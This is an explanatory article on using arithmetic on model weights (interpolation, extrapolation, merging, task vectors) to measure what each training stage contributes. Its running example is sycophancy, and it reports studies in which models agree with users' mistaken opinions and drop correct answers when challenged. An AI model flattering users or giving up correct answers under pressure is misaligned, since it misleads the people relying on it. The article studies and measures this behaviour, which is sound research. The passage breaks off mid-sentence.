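# Interpolating, extrapolating and merging model weights to measure what each training stage contributed

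## Training stages, checkpoints and arithmetic on weights

A language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs as they pass through its layers. Developers train the weights in stages, each with its own data and objective, and usually save the full set, called a checkpoint, when a stage ends. Because a checkpoint is a list of numbers, researchers can subtract one from another, scale the difference and add it back to the one they subtracted. This often produces a working model without further training. Researchers try to measure what a stage contributed to a behaviour by applying half of the change it made to the weights, or one and a half times the full change.

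Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter its users and to agree with them even when they are wrong. The obvious way to find out whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference tuning or reinforcement learning caused it is to run the same benchmark on every checkpoint. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this for three openly released model families and concluded that preference tuning is probably not the main source, because the SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the preference-tuned models' scores. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy more than doubled during preference tuning. Both papers tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

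| Sycophancy of OLMo 3 7B, in % | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Spares the user's self-image when giving advice (Yang and colleagues) | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Gives up a correct answer under rebuttal (Yang and colleagues) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
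| Gives up a correct answer when challenged (Blank and colleagues) | not tested | 12 | 32 | about the same |

The largest rise falls at SFT, preference tuning or reinforcement learning, depending on the row. The rows differ partly because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated two of these behaviours by testing 13 checkpoints from five lineages. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, but dropping a stated answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models and present in every later checkpoint. They also point out that an answer flips only when the user's claim moves the model by more than the original answer's lead, so a flip rate depends on both how far the claim moved the model and how firm the answer was to begin with.

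Better benchmarks would settle some of this, but even a perfect benchmark gives only two measurements per training stage, one before and one after. Arithmetic on the weights can provide more.

### The stages

In pre-training, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but has had no dedicated training as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses to instructions.

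Preference tuning trains a model using judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict those judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

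Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on another open model family, introduced the term for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification program. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Tülu developers ran RLVR after preference tuning, the same order used for OLMo 3.

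### Why the checkpoints can be subtracted

Each stage normally begins with the weights the last one left. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the small OLMo 2 1B, sets out the sequence: SFT starts from the end of a late phase of pre-training, DPO from the final SFT model, a first round of RLVR from the final DPO model and a second round from the end of the first. Training changes the values of the weights and leaves the architecture alone, so every weight in the DPO checkpoint has one exact counterpart in the SFT checkpoint. (Where a stage does add new parameters, only the shared ones can enter the subtraction.)

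The weights of one model can be subtracted from those of another if they share an architecture, but the difference is meaningful only if both models descend from the same earlier model. Two networks that start from different random weights may do the same job with different neurons, in which case weights in matching positions have little to do with each other. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) note in *Rewarded soups* that models trained from scratch generally aren't linearly connected, meaning that there is a rise in loss, called a barrier, on the straight line between their weights. Models fine-tuned from the same good pre-trained model usually stay close enough together to avoid this barrier.

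Subtracting a base model's weights from an SFT model's weights isolates the effect of SFT only if SFT started from that base. Otherwise, the difference also includes other training. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, SFT and preference-tuned or otherwise aligned checkpoints in seven lineages, and in two of them the base is easy to misidentify. According to its documentation, the InternLM2 SFT model was trained from InternLM2-Base, but the separately released InternLM2-7B had extra pre-training on top of InternLM2-Base. The SFT release of SmolLM2 also lists a parent with a longer context window than the published base model.

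Many developers publish no intermediate checkpoints. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) had to leave Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Qwen out of *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* for this reason. Studies of what each stage contributed therefore rely on a few open model families. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists complete public checkpoint chains from base to final model for OLMo 2 (four sizes from 1B to 32B), OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B, and a chain from SFT to final model for Tülu 3 8B.

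### The update and the coefficient α

Write θ for the full list of weights. The update of a stage is what the stage changed:

Δ = θ_after − θ_before

A model with a chosen amount of that update is

θ(α) = θ_before + α(θ_after − θ_before) = θ_before + αΔ

The formula applies to each weight separately. Setting α = 0 gives the model before the stage, and α = 1 gives the model after it. Using α between 0 and 1 is called interpolation, and using α outside that range is called extrapolation. An α above 1 exaggerates the change the stage made to the weights, while an α below 0 moves the weights in the opposite direction.

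A toy network with two weights shows the procedure. Its input is always 1, and it multiplies the input by the first weight and the result by the second, so its output is the product of the two weights. The weights are (1, 2) before the stage and (3, 1) after it, so the update is (2, −1).

| α | Weights | Output of the network | Mixture of the two end models' outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 2) | 2 | 2 |
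| 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | (4, 0.5) | 2 | 3.5 |

Plotting the third column against α gives a dose-response curve, which shows a measured behaviour as a function of how much of the update the model received. Although the weights change in equal steps, the output rises to just above 3 at α = 0.75, then falls, and at α = 1.5 is back to its value before the stage. This happens because the network multiplies one changed weight by another, which makes the output 2 + 3α − 2α². A real network has many layers in which this can happen. To plot the same kind of curve for a language model, researchers pick a grid of values for α, build a model at each, and run one benchmark on all of them, with no further training.

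### The line, the training path and the mixture

Training need not have followed the straight line from θ_before to θ_after. Suppose that training in the toy network first raised the first weight from 1 to 3 and then lowered the second from 2 to 1. A checkpoint saved between these two steps would have weights (3, 2) and output 6, which is far from the output at any point on the straight line. So the half-trained model is different from the model with half the update, and a dose-response curve does not show how the behaviour developed during training. Rame and colleagues plot separate curves for the checkpoints along each training run and for the interpolated models.

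Mixing outputs instead of weights means running both end models on the same input and averaging only their answers, which gives the last column of the table. For a language model, this usually means averaging logits, the raw scores the network assigns to each possible next token. The toy mixture follows a straight line by construction, whatever the network does inside, so a mixture can serve as a baseline for the curve produced by mixing weights. Mixing outputs also takes more compute, since two models must run instead of one.

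In practice, averaging models' weights and averaging their outputs can give similar results. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different training settings. Averaging the outputs gave 81.19% accuracy on the ImageNet test, and averaging the weights uniformly gave 79.97%. On five versions of the test with altered or unusual images, averaging the weights did slightly better, with 51.45% against 50.77%. These are averages over many runs of the same task, and they don't guarantee that the two methods agree for any particular behaviour or value of α.

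### Merging several updates

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. If they all started from the same θ_0, each has its own update Δ_i and can have its own coefficient:

θ = θ_0 + α_1Δ_1 + α_2Δ_2 + …

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), a theoretical analysis, uses this general form. The weighted average is the special case in which the coefficients sum to 1, because the copies of θ_0 inside the averaged models then add up to one θ_0. A plain average of two models therefore contains each update at half strength, and an average of four contains each at a quarter. When a behaviour fades in a merged model, this reduced strength may fully explain it, even if the models don't conflict. Rame and colleagues average policies trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point, each on a single reward.

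Successive stages of a pipeline start from different weights, since DPO begins where SFT ended. The base weights plus the SFT update plus the DPO update still equal the DPO checkpoint exactly, so researchers can scale the two updates separately or add the DPO update to a base model that never had SFT. The DPO update may not have the same effect on that model. Any part of the behaviour that appears only when both updates are present is their interaction.

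### Where the practice came from

Averaging checkpoints from a single training run goes back at least to 2016. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues extended it to separate fine-tuning runs from one pre-trained model to improve accuracy. Developers normally train many variants and keep only the best, but the averaged model was often more accurate than the best single variant.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and using the difference, called a "task vector", to edit the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. Subtracting a random vector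 of the same size in each layer left the figure at 4.8%, so the task vector's direction mattered, not just its size. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues extrapolated a model's weights past the end of preference tuning to get better-aligned models without more training, a method they named ExPO. Merging has since become ordinary engineering. For example, the training code behind *Olmo 3* (2025) includes a tool for it.

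The use of weight arithmetic to study models grew out of work on improving them, and that older purpose still affects what the papers report. Ilharco and colleagues chose their coefficient on held-out data, and Zheng and colleagues chose theirs by a reward model's score. This is reasonable for finding the best model, but measuring what a stage contributed also requires the results at other values of α, including those that made the model worse.

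### One convention for α

Different papers use the same letters for different quantities. From here on, α always has the meaning defined above, and numbers from papers with another convention are converted to match.

| Work | Formula in the paper | Value of α here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ilharco and colleagues | θ + λτ, with τ the update | λ |
| Zheng and colleagues (ExPO) | θ_1 + α(θ_1 − θ_0) | their α plus 1 |
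| Rame and colleagues | Σ λ_iθ_i, with the λ_i summing to 1 | λ_i, for the i-th update |

ExPO's values are the easiest to misread. Zheng and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 0.5, which corresponds to extrapolation from 1.1 to 1.5 but looks like interpolation.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, write the extrapolated weights as W_t0 + β(W_t1 − W_t0), where t0 and t1 are two moments in training. Their β equals α when t0 and t1 are the start and end of the stage, but often they are not. For example, with checkpoints from steps 0 and 300 and a target of step 900, β is 3, which means three times the update of the first 300 steps, not of the whole stage. The paper also uses the symbol α, but applies it to logits, so there it describes a mixture of outputs rather than weights.

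*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for code, uses α to interpolate from one finished policy to another. Neither policy is the model before the stage, so that α has no equivalent here, and α = 0.5 is an even blend of two trained models, not half of a stage.

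## Which causal question a point on the line answers

Suppose a model agrees with its users' mistakes 20% of the time after SFT and 40% of the time after preference tuning, and a model with half of the preference-tuning update does so 30% of the time. That 30% could bear on three questions:

1. What does applying this update at strength α do to the behaviour? Half of it raises the SFT model's rate by 10 percentage points.
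2. What would the model have been like if the stage had been shorter, weaker or absent? It is tempting to answer that half as much preference tuning would have given 30%.
3. What share of the final behaviour does each stage account for? It is tempting to say that preference tuning accounts for half of the 40%.

The measurement shows only the effect of the update. Claims about a different stage, or about how much credit each stage deserves, depend on further assumptions that need separate tests.

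### Applying the update

For a given prompt, a model's weights determine the probability of every possible response. If a researcher changes the weights but keeps the prompts, sampling settings and scoring the same, any difference in behaviour beyond sampling noise comes from the change in weights. No hidden common cause can produce the difference, because the researcher sets α directly instead of comparing models that happen to differ in it. This holds whether or not training could ever have reached those weights, so if the model at α = 3 writes gibberish, that is still the effect of applying three times the update.

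This answer holds only for one update added to one set of weights. Preference tuning might teach a model to soften its disagreements, but the same update would hardly show if added to a base model that doesn't yet answer questions. A claim about an update's effect is therefore incomplete without specifying the weights it was added to, including any other updates already in them.

### Changing or skipping the stage

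*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a training stage using the potential-outcomes framework from statistics, which compares what happened under a treatment with what would have happened to the same subject without it. The treatment here is the stage, so its effect is the final model's behaviour minus the behaviour of a model that skipped the stage's training steps but still went through all the later ones.

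For the last stage of a pipeline, the model without that stage already exists as the checkpoint at α = 0, because no training follows. Getting the model without an earlier stage requires rerunning the later stages from weights that haven't been through it. Subtracting the earlier stage's update from the final model doesn't give the same result, because the later stages would have produced different updates.

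Subtracting a stage's update from the final weights can give a different result from skipping that stage in training. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, SFT moves it to 4, and reinforcement learning (RL) then closes half of the distance to a target of 10, which takes it to 7. Subtracting the SFT update of 4 leaves 3, which is the RL update. But if the developers had skipped SFT, RL would have closed half of the distance from 0 to 10 and ended at 5. SFT's effect on the final weight is therefore 2, half the size of its update, because RL would have made up for part of the missing change. If RL had run all the way to the target, SFT would have had no effect on the final weight.

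Zhang and colleagues estimate this kind of compensation without retraining. They carry each training step's change forward through every later step, using the curvature of the loss to estimate how the later steps would have differed. In the example above, this halves the SFT update. Plain subtraction amounts to assuming that later training leaves the change as it was.

Their estimate is a first-order approximation, and their bound on its error grows exponentially with the number of steps between the start of the stage and the end of training. Early stages should therefore be the hardest to assess. Zhang and colleagues tested the method by retraining models with a stage left out and correlating the estimated effects with the real ones across test examples. The average correlation was 0.95 for small networks that recognise handwritten digits. It ranged from 0.55 to 0.98 across the stages of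 three larger tasks: classifying faces, detecting toxic comments and reading chest X-rays. The lowest value was for a first stage, as expected, but on the X-rays the last stage had the lowest correlation. A high correlation shows only that the estimate orders the examples correctly, and its size could still be wrong. None of these tests involved preference tuning or reinforcement learning of a language model, so finding out whether later stages would have compensated for a missing SFT stage still requires retraining.

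Treating a point on the line as the result of a shorter stage requires a different assumption, that training moved along the straight line. Intermediate checkpoints can test this, but one measure is not enough. If sycophancy rises smoothly from 20% to 40% both along the line and during training, some α will match any intermediate checkpoint on sycophancy, whatever path training took. A match supports the assumption only if the same α also matches the checkpoint on other measures, such as accuracy or response length.

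A "weaker" training stage could mean one with a lower learning rate, fewer examples or a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model. Interpolation mimics one of these changes only if that change would have produced a shorter update in the same direction. Training the weaker stage and comparing the resulting model with the interpolated one tests this directly.

### Two updates and four models

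Credit becomes difficult once two updates affect the same behaviour. Take a pipeline that runs SFT and then RL, and build four models by adding neither update to the base, one of them, or both. Suppose the behaviour occurs at these rates:

| | Without the RL update | With the RL update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the SFT update | 10% | 12% |
| With the SFT update | 20% | 50% |

On its own, the SFT update adds 10 points and the RL update adds 2. If the two effects simply added up, the model with both would be at 22%. It is at 50%, and the other 28 points are the interaction:

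50 − 20 − 12 + 10 = 28

An interaction of this size would make sense if, for instance, SFT taught the model to answer as an assistant and RL changed what the assistant tends to say. The RL update would then have little effect on a base model, which only continues text.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale on which it is measured. Suppose instead that each update alone raises a rate from 10% to 25%, and both together raise it to 50%. In percentage points, the interaction is 50 − 25 − 25 + 10 = 10. In odds, the rates are 1 to 9, 1 to 3 and 1 to 1, so each update triples the odds whether or not the other is present, and there is no interaction. The larger interaction in the table remains on the odds scale, because multiplying the odds ratios of its two updates predicts about 23% for the model with both, still far below 50%.

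*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026), which adds RL updates to other checkpoints, reports that its SFT and RL updates are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to each other). It contrasts this evidence with earlier work that gave no formal grounds for assuming that such updates can be combined linearly. But even exactly orthogonal updates can interact. In the earlier toy network, the output is the product of two weights, which start at (1, 2). Suppose one update changes only the first weight, by (2, 0), and an orthogonal update changes only the second, by (0, −1). The output is 2 with neither update, 6 with only the first, 1 with only the second and 3 with both, so the interaction is 3 − 6 − 1 + 2 = −2.

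For small updates Δ₁ and Δ₂, and a behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, the interaction is approximately

Δ₁ᵀ H Δ₂

where H is the table of second derivatives, which records how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. Orthogonality means that Δ₁ᵀΔ₂ is zero, and that leaves Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂ free to take any value.

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, measured a term of this kind inside single training steps. They taught small language models one classification task and then another, and split each step of the second task into a part due to the current gradient and a part due to momentum, the optimiser's running average of earlier gradients. In one step of the model Pythia-410M, curvature along the momentum part added 0.082 nats (the unit of loss) to the loss on the old task, and curvature along the current part added 0.013. The interaction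 between the two parts subtracted 0.054, more than half of the combined increase. The interaction in total old-task loss was large enough to count as material in only one of the 87 sampled steps of Pythia and SmolLM2 that passed the numerical checks. However, a whole stage is much longer than a step, and the interaction term scales with the product of the two updates' lengths, so making both updates ten times longer multiplies their first-order effects by 10 and this term by 100.

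### Dividing the credit

The two updates in the table raised the behaviour by 40 points between them. One way to divide the credit is to add the updates one at a time and credit each with the rise it brings. The result depends on the order:

| Order | Credit to SFT | Credit to RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT first, then RL | 10 | 30 |
| RL first, then SFT | 38 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 24 | 16 |

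Whichever update comes second is credited with the whole interaction. The common practice of benchmarking successive checkpoints gives the top row. It therefore attributes the 28 points entirely to RL, although they would not have appeared without the SFT update.

The bottom row is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that averages each player's contribution over all possible orders. With two updates, each is credited with its effect alone plus half of the interaction, which gives 10 + 14 = 24 for SFT and 2 + 14 = 16 for RL. The credits always add up to the total change. But splitting the interaction equally is a convention that no measurement could confirm.

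The number of models grows quickly as updates are added. SFT, preference tuning and RL can be combined in eight ways, and training produces checkpoints for only four of them. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) wanted to divide credit among nine sources of preference data, which would ordinarily mean training 511 models. They considered DPO and similar methods, assuming that training on each source reaches its exact optimum and always uses the latest model as the reference. They proved that each source then changes the relative log-probabilities of two responses by a fixed amount, whatever the order of training. Nine single-source models are therefore enough to compute the response scores for every combination.

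Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues also trained on the sources in different orders. The differences between orders stayed within twice the variation between repeated runs of the same order. This is good evidence that order matters little among sources of preference data in that setup. It doesn't carry over to SFT followed by RL, where the objective changes between stages. Also, the changes that add up are in log-probabilities, not weights. Tamine and colleagues stress that the credit is relative to the chosen measure of quality, so the same source can receive a different score when a different reward model is the judge.

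### The model that nobody trained

Three of the four models in the example are checkpoints. The researcher constructed the fourth, the model with the RL update alone (at 12%), by taking the update from an RL run that started at the SFT checkpoint and adding it to the base. Running RL from the base would have given a different update.

RL trains a model on its own responses, so the starting model determines which responses there are to reward. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compared RL with and without prior SFT on school mathematics problems. RL without SFT eventually improved, but it needed a lot of exploration to find high-reward responses. SFT gave RL a strong start, and this advantage was greatest early in training and then shrank.

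The choice of model can change which stage gets more credit. Suppose RL from the base would really have produced the behaviour at 35%, and keep the other three figures. The interaction falls from 28 points to 50 − 20 − 35 + 10 = 5, and the Shapley credits become 12.5 for SFT and 27.5 for RL. With two stages, the gap between the Shapley credits equals the gap between the two single-stage models, so the ranking of the stages depends on the figure used for the unobserved RL-only model. Using 12% answers a question about two updates, while using 35% answers one about two ways of training. Both questions are legitimate, but researchers have to state which one they mean.

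In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained both single-stage models. They applied SFT and RLVR separately to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the same dataset, and then merged the results. The model with both updates was made by merging and may differ from a model trained with SFT and then RLVR.

They also report that the two updates have opposite signs in 44.91% of the weights and call this severe interference. Two unrelated updates would have opposite signs in about half of the weights, so the figure alone is weak evidence of a conflict. Measuring the behaviour of all four models would show whether the updates interfere.

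### Credit for layers depends on the path

Researchers may also want to divide the credit within an update, for example among layers. Let B(θ) be the behaviour of a model with weights θ. Its gradient ∇B lists how fast the behaviour changes as each weight changes. The slope of the dose-response curve at α is the gradient at that point multiplied by the update, weight by weight, and summed. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives

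B(θ_after) − B(θ_before) = ∫₀¹ ∇B(θ_before + αΔ) · Δ dα

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the slope of a measure along the line recovers the whole change in that measure, even if it changes at an uneven rate. The measure must vary continuously with the weights. A count of correct answers changes in jumps and has a slope of zero between them, so researchers use the probability of an answer or the loss instead.

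The slope at α = 0 can have the wrong sign. Ruscio and colleagues describe one training step of an OLMo model where the initial slope predicted that the loss on earlier material would fall by 0.130 nats, but it rose by 0.288. Integrating along the step gave +0.310 for the momentum part and −0.022 for the current gradient, which sum to the actual change. In their larger sample of Pythia and SmolLM2 steps, the initial slope had the right sign and outweighed the curvature correction in 17 of 19 large increases in loss. Still, the slope isn't guaranteed to be reliable even over one small step, and a training stage is the sum of many steps.

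Because the integral is a sum over weights, it splits into one part per weight or layer, and the parts add up to the total. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this calculation for a network's inputs, and the mathematics is the same for weights. Every path between the two endpoints gives the same total. The parts depend on the path, as the toy network shows when it goes from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and its output rises from 2 to 3:

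| Path | Credit to the first weight | Credit to the second weight | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| First weight changes first | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Second weight changes first | +2 | −1 | +1 |

Here the straight line agrees with the average of the two orders, but Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where it does not. The output is the smaller of two numbers, which go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). On the straight line the first number is always the smaller one, so it gets all the credit, while averaging over the two orders gives each number half. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables equally, which is a reason to prefer it as a convention, but Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these two answers as somewhat subjective.

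The credit a layer gets along a path also doesn't predict what would have happened if that layer had stayed fixed. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided the change in loss among weights along the path that training took. In an image classifier, the first and last layers raised the loss on balance while the others lowered it. Freezing the first layer at its starting values stopped it from raising the loss, but the other layers then lowered the loss less, and the final model was no better. Freezing the last layer did improve training.

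A researcher can also intervene on one part of a network at a time, moving it along the line while the rest stays at its trained values. *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) did this with an image classifier. When the whole network moved, the loss stayed flat until close to the trained end, while the curves for individual blocks ranged from a steady decline to a barrier. The block curves measure the effect of one block's changes inside an otherwise finished model, and they need not add up to the curve for the whole network.

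### Controls

Even a claim limited to the effect of an update needs some controls. The two models on the line should share a starting point, because otherwise the update includes other training, as it does when a researcher subtracts the wrong base model. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) separates the parts of such a mixed update. It considers merging a multimodal model V with a reasoning model R, whose RL training started from a third checkpoint, B. Ordinary interpolation then applies two differences at once:

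V + α(R − V) = V + α(B − V) + α(R − B)

Only R − B comes from RL, so a better score at α = 0.5 could just as well come from B − V, which existed before RL began.

A shared starting point is not enough to isolate one cause if several things changed afterwards. *Correctness vs Efficiency*, whose policies differed only in how strictly the reward tested their code, argues that extrapolation is meaningful only when "α corresponds to one controlled difference". An ordinary preference-tuning stage changes the prompts, the responses and the objective together, so its update can be evidence about the effect of the whole stage, but not that the preference judgements rather than the prompts caused the behaviour.

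Subtracting one trained model from another doesn't necessarily fix this. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) subtracts an SFT model from a model trained on the same data with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to cancel what both models learned from the data. According to *Knowledge is Not Enough*, both models came from the same base, so the difference equals the RL update minus the SFT update. Adding it to a model applies the RL update and reverses the SFT update. The reversal could dominate. In the pair that Yuan and colleagues trained, the SFT update was about 30 times as long as the RLVR update.

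A study should test whether the direction of an update matters by comparing it with a random vector of equal length. Ilharco and colleagues used such a control, and their random vector left GPT-2's toxicity unchanged. The lengths should match within each layer as well as overall, since stages concentrate their changes in different places. In Yuan and colleagues' models, the output layer held about nine times as many of the largest RLVR changes as of the largest SFT changes. A random vector is still a weak control, because nearly all random directions have little to do with any particular behaviour. An equally long update from training on unrelated data is a stronger control, and it would also reveal effects that any further training produces.

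Ruscio and colleagues made this stricter kind of comparison for single steps. They erased the optimiser's momentum and rescaled the new step to the length of the original, block by block. In one run of SmolLM2, the original step raised the loss on the old task by 0.080 nats, while the replacement lowered it by 0.036. With another random seed, both steps lowered the loss, and the original lowered it more.

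That reversal is also a reason to repeat the whole training run with different seeds. A stage's update comes from one run. Testing it on thousands of prompts makes the estimate for that run more precise but doesn't show what another run would have given. Even the basic shape of the line can vary between seeds. Vlaar and Frankle trained an image classifier without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and found barriers for some seeds but not others. Measured variation between seeds in language models is covered later, with the retraining evidence.

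Every point on the curve also needs a fluency check. A model that no longer writes coherent text will also stop flattering its users, and a sycophancy benchmark may count this as an improvement. Sorting all outputs into mutually exclusive categories, including one for unusable text, helps because a fall in one category then has to appear as a rise in another. *Correctness vs Efficiency* does this for programs, and its category for unreadable output shows that its most extreme models are breaking down.

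Finally, a study should measure the behaviour in several ways. When Ruscio and colleagues taught Pythia a second task with new answer words, its accuracy on the first task fell to zero in all three runs when any word counted as a possible answer. When they compared only the two original answer words, accuracy was still 63%, 78% and 81%, where guessing would give about 50%. The models had largely stopped producing the old answers but often still ranked the right one above the wrong one. For the same weights, a dose-response curve would have shown complete forgetting with the first score and partial loss with the second.

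## Why a behaviour may or may not scale with an update

Half an update has half the effect only if the behaviour changes at a constant rate along the line between the weights before and after the update. It may not, because the network's outputs may not change in proportion to its weights, or the score may not change in proportion to the outputs. A dose-response curve combines the two relationships, so a bend in the curve doesn't by itself show which one caused it.

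### Slope, curvature and the cross term

Let B(θ) again be the behaviour score of a model with weights θ. If B varies smoothly, a Taylor expansion around the weights before the stage gives

B(θ_before + αΔ) ≈ B(θ_before) + α ∇B·Δ + ½α² ΔᵀHΔ

The first-order term, α∇B·Δ, is α times the slope of the curve at α = 0. If this were the only term, half an update would have half the effect. The curvature term, ½α²ΔᵀHΔ, contains H, the matrix of second derivatives, and grows with the square of α. It is four times as large at α = 1 as at α = 0.5, and nine times as large at α = 1.5. Curvature that has little effect in interpolation can therefore dominate in extrapolation.

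The toy network's output was 2 + 3α − 2α², so the slope is 3 and the curvature term is −2α². The expansion is exact there because the output is a product of only two weights. A language model also has higher-order terms, which matter more as α grows.

Three models are enough to estimate the slope and the curvature if the higher-order terms are small. If B(α) is the score at α, the coefficient of α² is 2[B(0) − 2B(0.5) + B(1)], and the slope is B(1) − B(0) minus that coefficient. The toy network's outputs of 2, 3 and 3 give the correct coefficient, −2, and the correct slope, 3. A fourth model can then be used to test the estimate. The estimate correctly predicts the toy network's output of 2 at α = 1.5. A wrong prediction for a real model would mean that higher-order terms matter.

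With two updates, the expansion is

B(θ_0 + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂) ≈ B(θ_0) + α₁∇B·Δ₁ + α₂∇B·Δ₂ + ½α₁²Δ₁ᵀHΔ₁ + ½α₂²Δ₂ᵀHΔ₂ + α₁α₂Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

The final term, the cross term, is the interaction, and it is proportional to the product of the two coefficients. A plain average of two models, with α₁ = α₂ = 0.5, therefore contains half of each first-order effect but only a quarter of the interaction. In the earlier example, the behaviour is at 10% in the base model, SFT adds 10 points, RL adds 2 and their interaction adds 28. If neither update has curvature of its own, the model with both at half strength will be at 10 + 5 + 1 + 7 = 23%, whereas halving the total gain of 40 points would give 30%.

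### Why stacked layers produce curvature

Suppose a network consists of two linear layers, so that it multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. Let D₁ and D₂ be the parts of a single update that belong to these layers. At coefficient α, the output is

y(α) = (W₂ + αD₂)(W₁ + αD₁)x = W₂W₁x + α(D₂W₁ + W₂D₁)x + α²D₂D₁x

Each weight changes linearly with α, and each layer is linear on its own, but the output still contains an α² term because the change in the second layer acts on an input that the change in the first layer has altered. A stack of L linear layers produces powers up to α^L, and the nonlinear operations in a real network add more.

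Small changes can compound across layers. If 30 layers in a chain each multiply their input by a single number, and an update raises each number by 1%, the full update raises the output by 35%, since 1.01³⁰ ≈ 1.35. Half the update raises it by 16%, which is 46% of the full effect and close to linear. Three times the update raises it by 143%, whereas linear scaling would give 104%. Real layers don't combine this simply, but the example shows how an effect can be nearly linear when the update is scaled between 0 and 1 and much less so at larger scales.

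The size of the α² term in a language model has to be measured. Wang and colleagues expanded a layer's output in the same way, with its weights and input both changing linearly over the steps of RLVR. In a representative layer, the quadratic term was negligible next to the linear one. Most of the change in the layer's output came from the change in its input, where the effects of small weight changes in earlier layers had accumulated.

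### The tangent regime

If the curvature of the outputs is negligible, the network can be replaced by its tangent at the starting weights:

f(x; θ_0 + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + Δ·∇f(x; θ_0)

Here f is the network's output on input x, for example its logits. Researchers call this the tangent or lazy regime, because the weights move so little that the gradients stay nearly constant during training. They also call it the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, after a function that measures how similar the gradients are for two inputs. For certain kinds of training, the approximation becomes exact as the network's layers become infinitely wide.

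It is less clear how well the approximation describes the fine-tuning of language models. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites experiments that support it for pre-trained language models. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) note in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that it held in some earlier experiments but not others. They therefore penalise distance from the pre-trained weights and prove a bound on how far the fine-tuned model can get from its linearised version.

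Part of the proof limits how far the weights can move. After training for time t with a penalty of strength c, the limit is proportional to (1 − e^(−ct))/c, which levels off at 1/c. Without the penalty, the limit grows in proportion to t. This is a reason to expect more curvature after a long stage than after a short one, although an upper limit doesn't show how far the weights actually move. The proof also assumes squared loss, which SFT, DPO and RLVR don't normally use.

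### Updates that act on separate inputs

Weight arithmetic can work outside the tangent regime. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP on eight classification tasks, then applied each update to the tangent approximation of the pre-trained model. If fine-tuning had stayed in the tangent regime, the approximation would have been about as accurate as the fine-tuned model, but it was much less accurate.

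They also added all eight updates together, with one shared coefficient chosen separately for each method:

| Average accuracy on the eight tasks, in % | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trained model | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Updates added to the real network | 71.4 | 85.1 |
| Same updates added to the tangent approximation | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| Updates trained and added in the tangent approximation | 76.5 | 88.5 |

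The real network beat the tangent approximation with the same updates, so its nonlinear part was contributing to the merged model. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain the success of the merging by a property they call weight disentanglement. Suppose that each task i has its own set of inputs, and that the sets don't overlap. The model is disentangled if

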